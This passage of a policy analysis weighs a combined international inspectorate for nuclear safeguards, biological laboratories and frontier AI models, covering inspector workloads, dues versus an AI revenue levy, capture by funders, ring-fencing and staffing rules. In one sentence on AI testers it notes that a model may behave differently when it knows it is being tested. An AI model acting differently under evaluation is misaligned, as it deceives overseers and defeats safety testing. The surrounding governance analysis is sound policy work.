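Ten AI companies could thus need almost as much work as all the world's safeguarded nuclear sites. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, especially for AI, where automated tests might replace many of the testers. Yearly visits to BSL-3 laboratories would take nearly three times the IAEA's fieldwork. The industry experts who criticised the 2001 protocol would have called a two-day visit too short, and sending seven inspectors to each laboratory for five days would raise the total to 175,000 inspector-days. An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does, would take 25 years to visit all 5,000 laboratories.

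Governments have tended to respond by narrowing the list. The United States' *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization* (2024), which ten other governments co-sponsored, proposed visits to maximum-containment laboratories that a government owns, runs or mostly funds, and to the headquarters of declared biodefence programmes. The organisation would schedule visits well in advance, and hosts would not have to reveal security or commercial secrets. The organisation could be much smaller than the OPCW, which has about 450 permanent staff. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium published a related idea limited to the relatively few "high-risk" states with biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories.

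A list of this kind is affordable to inspect, and it directs inspectors to governments, one of which ran the largest known biological weapons programme. But a government could pass a cooperative inspection of a declared laboratory while growing anthrax somewhere else. Audits of national regulators have the same weakness, though they would improve safety at thousands of legitimate laboratories at low cost.

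The three jobs also need different people. Nuclear inspectors have to be good at measurement and accounting, and biological inspectors at judging whether a site fits its stated purpose. AI testers may hardly travel, but they need access to an unreleased model, a lot of computing power and the skill to notice when a model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

A single pool of inspectors would therefore save little. The institution could share translators, travel arrangements, legal agreements with host countries, secure storage and interview training. Some laboratories could also handle more than one hazard. The American paper suggests that a biological organisation could use the OPCW's technical resources, because both conventions cover toxins. Mixed teams would make sense for a few tasks, such as testing whether an AI model helps people make pathogens, or inspecting a government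 that runs several weapons programmes, as Iraq did.

### Assessed contributions or an industry levy

The largest contributors often pay their assessed contributions late, and a combined body would probably have the same problem. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that by 31 August the United States had paid nothing towards its 2026 dues of $65.9 million and €43.7 million, and that it owed even more from earlier years. The United States was assessed at 22% of the total, and China at just over 20%. Late payment could be a bigger problem for a combined body, because weapons inspections are much more controversial than farming statistics.

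AI companies could afford to replace much of this money. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone. The comparison below assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| Yearly budget | Approximate size | What $68 million would cover |
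|---|---|---|
| IAEA regular budget | $508 million | 13% |
| IAEA safeguards | $198 million | 34% |
| OPCW | $95 million | 71% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $2 million | 34 years |

Suppose a combined inspectorate spent $400 million a year: $200 million on nuclear safeguards, roughly what the IAEA spends now, and $100 million each on biology and AI. Who would pay the most depends heavily on the rule for dividing the cost.

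| Funding rule | Largest payer | Its share | Share of money from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale of assessments | US government | 22% | 22% |
| IAEA base rates | US government | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% levy on three American developers of Anthropic's size, with states paying the rest on the UN scale | Each developer | 17% | 62% |
| 0.1% levy on all of Alphabet's revenue | Alphabet | About 100% | About 100% |

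The three developers would together pay $204 million, and the US government would owe 22% of the remaining $196 million. No single payer's share would be as large as the United States' share is under the UN scale. But a treaty can't tax an American company directly, so Congress would have to impose the levy and an American agency collect it. Counting its own dues, the US government could then withhold 62% of the budget.

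How much a levy would raise from Alphabet, Google's parent company, depends on which revenue it covers. Alphabet takes in over $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising, and a levy on all of it would pay for the entire institution. A levy only on AI revenue would need rules for counting revenue from advertisements that an AI model wrote and placed, and Google's accountants would be better at applying those rules than the institution's.

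Income from a levy also rises and falls with the market. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so the same levy would have raised $5.6 million a year. An inspectorate can't hire twelve times as many testers in a year, or keep paying them if sales collapse.

The other hazards have weaker tax bases. Raising $200 million from the world's 411 power reactors would require an average charge of about $490,000 per reactor, less than half of what American operators pay INPO. Operators could afford it, but those in the United States and China would be paying mainly for inspections in other countries. Raising $100 million from 5,000 biology laboratories would require $20,000 from each. A drug company could easily pay that, but a public health laboratory in a poor country might close its BSL-3 room or stop reporting it.

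The strongest financial argument for a merger is probably that a combined budget could use contributions from AI developers to fund oversight of life-science laboratories. Developers would object to paying for the mistakes of university laboratories, but their own products may increase the danger from those laboratories. A contribution towards screening DNA orders would therefore be easier to defend than one towards counting uranium.

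### How money could shift attention between hazards

Koremenos and colleagues expect members that contribute more to demand more control, and the other members to grant it so that they stay. In a combined institution, a large funder could also influence which hazard received attention.

If an AI levy raised $100 million in its first year and $300 million a few years later, while the other two budgets stayed the same, AI's share of the total would grow from 25% to 50%. The director would spend more time with developers, ambitious staff would move to the AI department, and the shared computer system would be designed for AI tests first. Biology could be neglected without anyone deciding to neglect it, even if the developers didn't want lenient treatment. They would still gain a say over how the inspectorate tested them.

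A state's dues could have the opposite effect. If the United States disliked a ruling on one company's AI model and withheld its 22% share of the $400 million budget, the institution would lose $88 million. The nuclear department has inspection duties under existing agreements with more than 180 states, so the director might protect its $200 million and cut the rest. Biology and AI would then share $112 million instead of $200 million, a 44% cut that could end visits to pathogen laboratories in other countries.

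There is little evidence that a merger would make the United States pay more reliably. American governments care about inspections in Iran and might hesitate to underfund an institution that carried them out, but the United States already pays the IAEA late.

Separate institutions would still have this problem. Cihon and colleagues argue that a single body makes lobbying cheaper by giving lobbyists one place to go, but they add that powerful parties can send people to every meeting of a scattered system when weaker ones can't. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford an office at each of three institutions, while a small country or a campaign group may have to choose one.

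### Do the remedies work?

Ring-fencing would give each hazard a budget that the director could not spend on another. In the example of the withheld American dues, each department would lose 22%, and biology would keep $78 million. This works only if each hazard has its own bank account and reserve. If all the money sits in one account, a director who can't pay the nuclear inspectors in August will borrow money budgeted for biology.

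Ring-fencing would not protect common services such as the headquarters, security and the director's time. It can also preserve a bad division of money. If governments had fixed the shares in 2020, AI would have received very little. Members could allow transfers when both affected chambers agree, and review the shares every three years. Koremenos and colleagues would expect such reviews to be harder in a larger body, because each renegotiation gives more governments a chance to demand something.

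If a formula sets the levy, companies can't bargain over each payment and officials can't reward a friendly company with a lower one. Iraq's oil money funded UNSCOM in this way, but UNSCOM still depended on the governments that lent it staff. An AI inspectorate with a secure income would likewise depend on developers if it had to borrow their computers and testers.

The formula would need to limit sharp changes in payments. With a two-year average, Anthropic would have paid about $37 million instead of $68 million, and a reserve could hold any excess over the planned budget. Members could also cap each company's share, much as the UN scale caps the United States at 22%. The levy should fund the AI account and the common services, with a fixed part for biology that developers could not renegotiate each year. These measures would not protect the funding if Congress repealed the levy.

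Limits on staff moving to and from industry are the hardest remedy to apply equally across departments. The nuclear department could require a long break between working for an operator and inspecting it, because reactors and accounting methods change slowly. But a tester who spent two years away from a frontier AI company would be several generations of models behind. A strict rule for AI testers would protect the institution's independence, but they might not understand the systems they were testing.

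A better rule for AI would let testers come straight from industry but bar them from work involving a former employer for several years. When they left, the institution could pay them for six months or a year, during which they could not join a company they had tested. With only ten companies to inspect, someone who had worked for two of them could not do a fifth of the work, so the department would need more staff than estimated. The same rules should apply to people on loan from governments.

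These measures work best together. A ring-fenced budget can still run out if the institution's income is not secure, and an institution with secure income but no independent staff would repeat UNSCOM's mistake. Even together, the measures would do little to change how members vote, so a state with a seat in every chamber could still refuse to act on a finding that embarrassed it.

### If the holders change

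More private reactor builders would cause the least trouble. In a state without nuclear weapons, a start-up's reactor would come under the same safeguards as a state utility's. At the present rate, a hundred new sites would add about 1,100 inspector-days a year, an increase of 8%, and the IAEA already expects its workload to keep growing. Some new designs use uranium enriched to nearly 20%, but the standard safeguards agreement's rules on short-notice visits already cover such fuel. The larger risk is that a start-up fails and leaves its government with fuel that nobody has the money to guard.

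The spread of AI through open-weight models would weaken the design much more. If 100 developers instead of ten could build models with dangerous abilities, testing them at the same rate would take 120,000 inspector-days, more than eight times the IAEA's fieldwork. People who run free models on their own machines would also pay no levy. Members could instead levy chip sales and inspect data centres. Quarterly visits to the hundred largest centres would take only 3,200 inspector-days, but inspectors would learn nothing about copies of models that people had already downloaded.

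AI would then resemble biology, with too many holders to visit and a need to control whatever a misuser still had to buy. A combined institution would have an advantage because it could move money from testing models to checking DNA suppliers, and its AI staff could tell the biologists which kinds of order to expect. Separate agencies would have to negotiate that transfer between two budgets and two sets of members. Rigid ring-fencing would remove this advantage. The rule that protects biology from AI money in good times could also keep that money from biology when it was most useful.

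Government control of AI companies would also strain the institution. If a state took over a developer, the company's vote in the AI chamber would become a second vote for its government. The treaty should therefore cancel a company's seat once a state owns it or directs its work. The levy would also raise less, because a state laboratory may sell nothing. If the US government took over two of the three developers in the funding example and stopped selling their models, the institution would lose $136 million of the $400 million.

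Access for inspectors would be an even bigger problem. The United States and China would probably want to keep inspectors out of a national AI programme, as they do with their nuclear weapons work. A treaty could require each state to admit inspectors whoever owned the developer, and to replace any lost levy from its own budget. Governments might agree to that while the companies were private, but a government that had just taken over a developer for military reasons would have a strong motive to break that promise.
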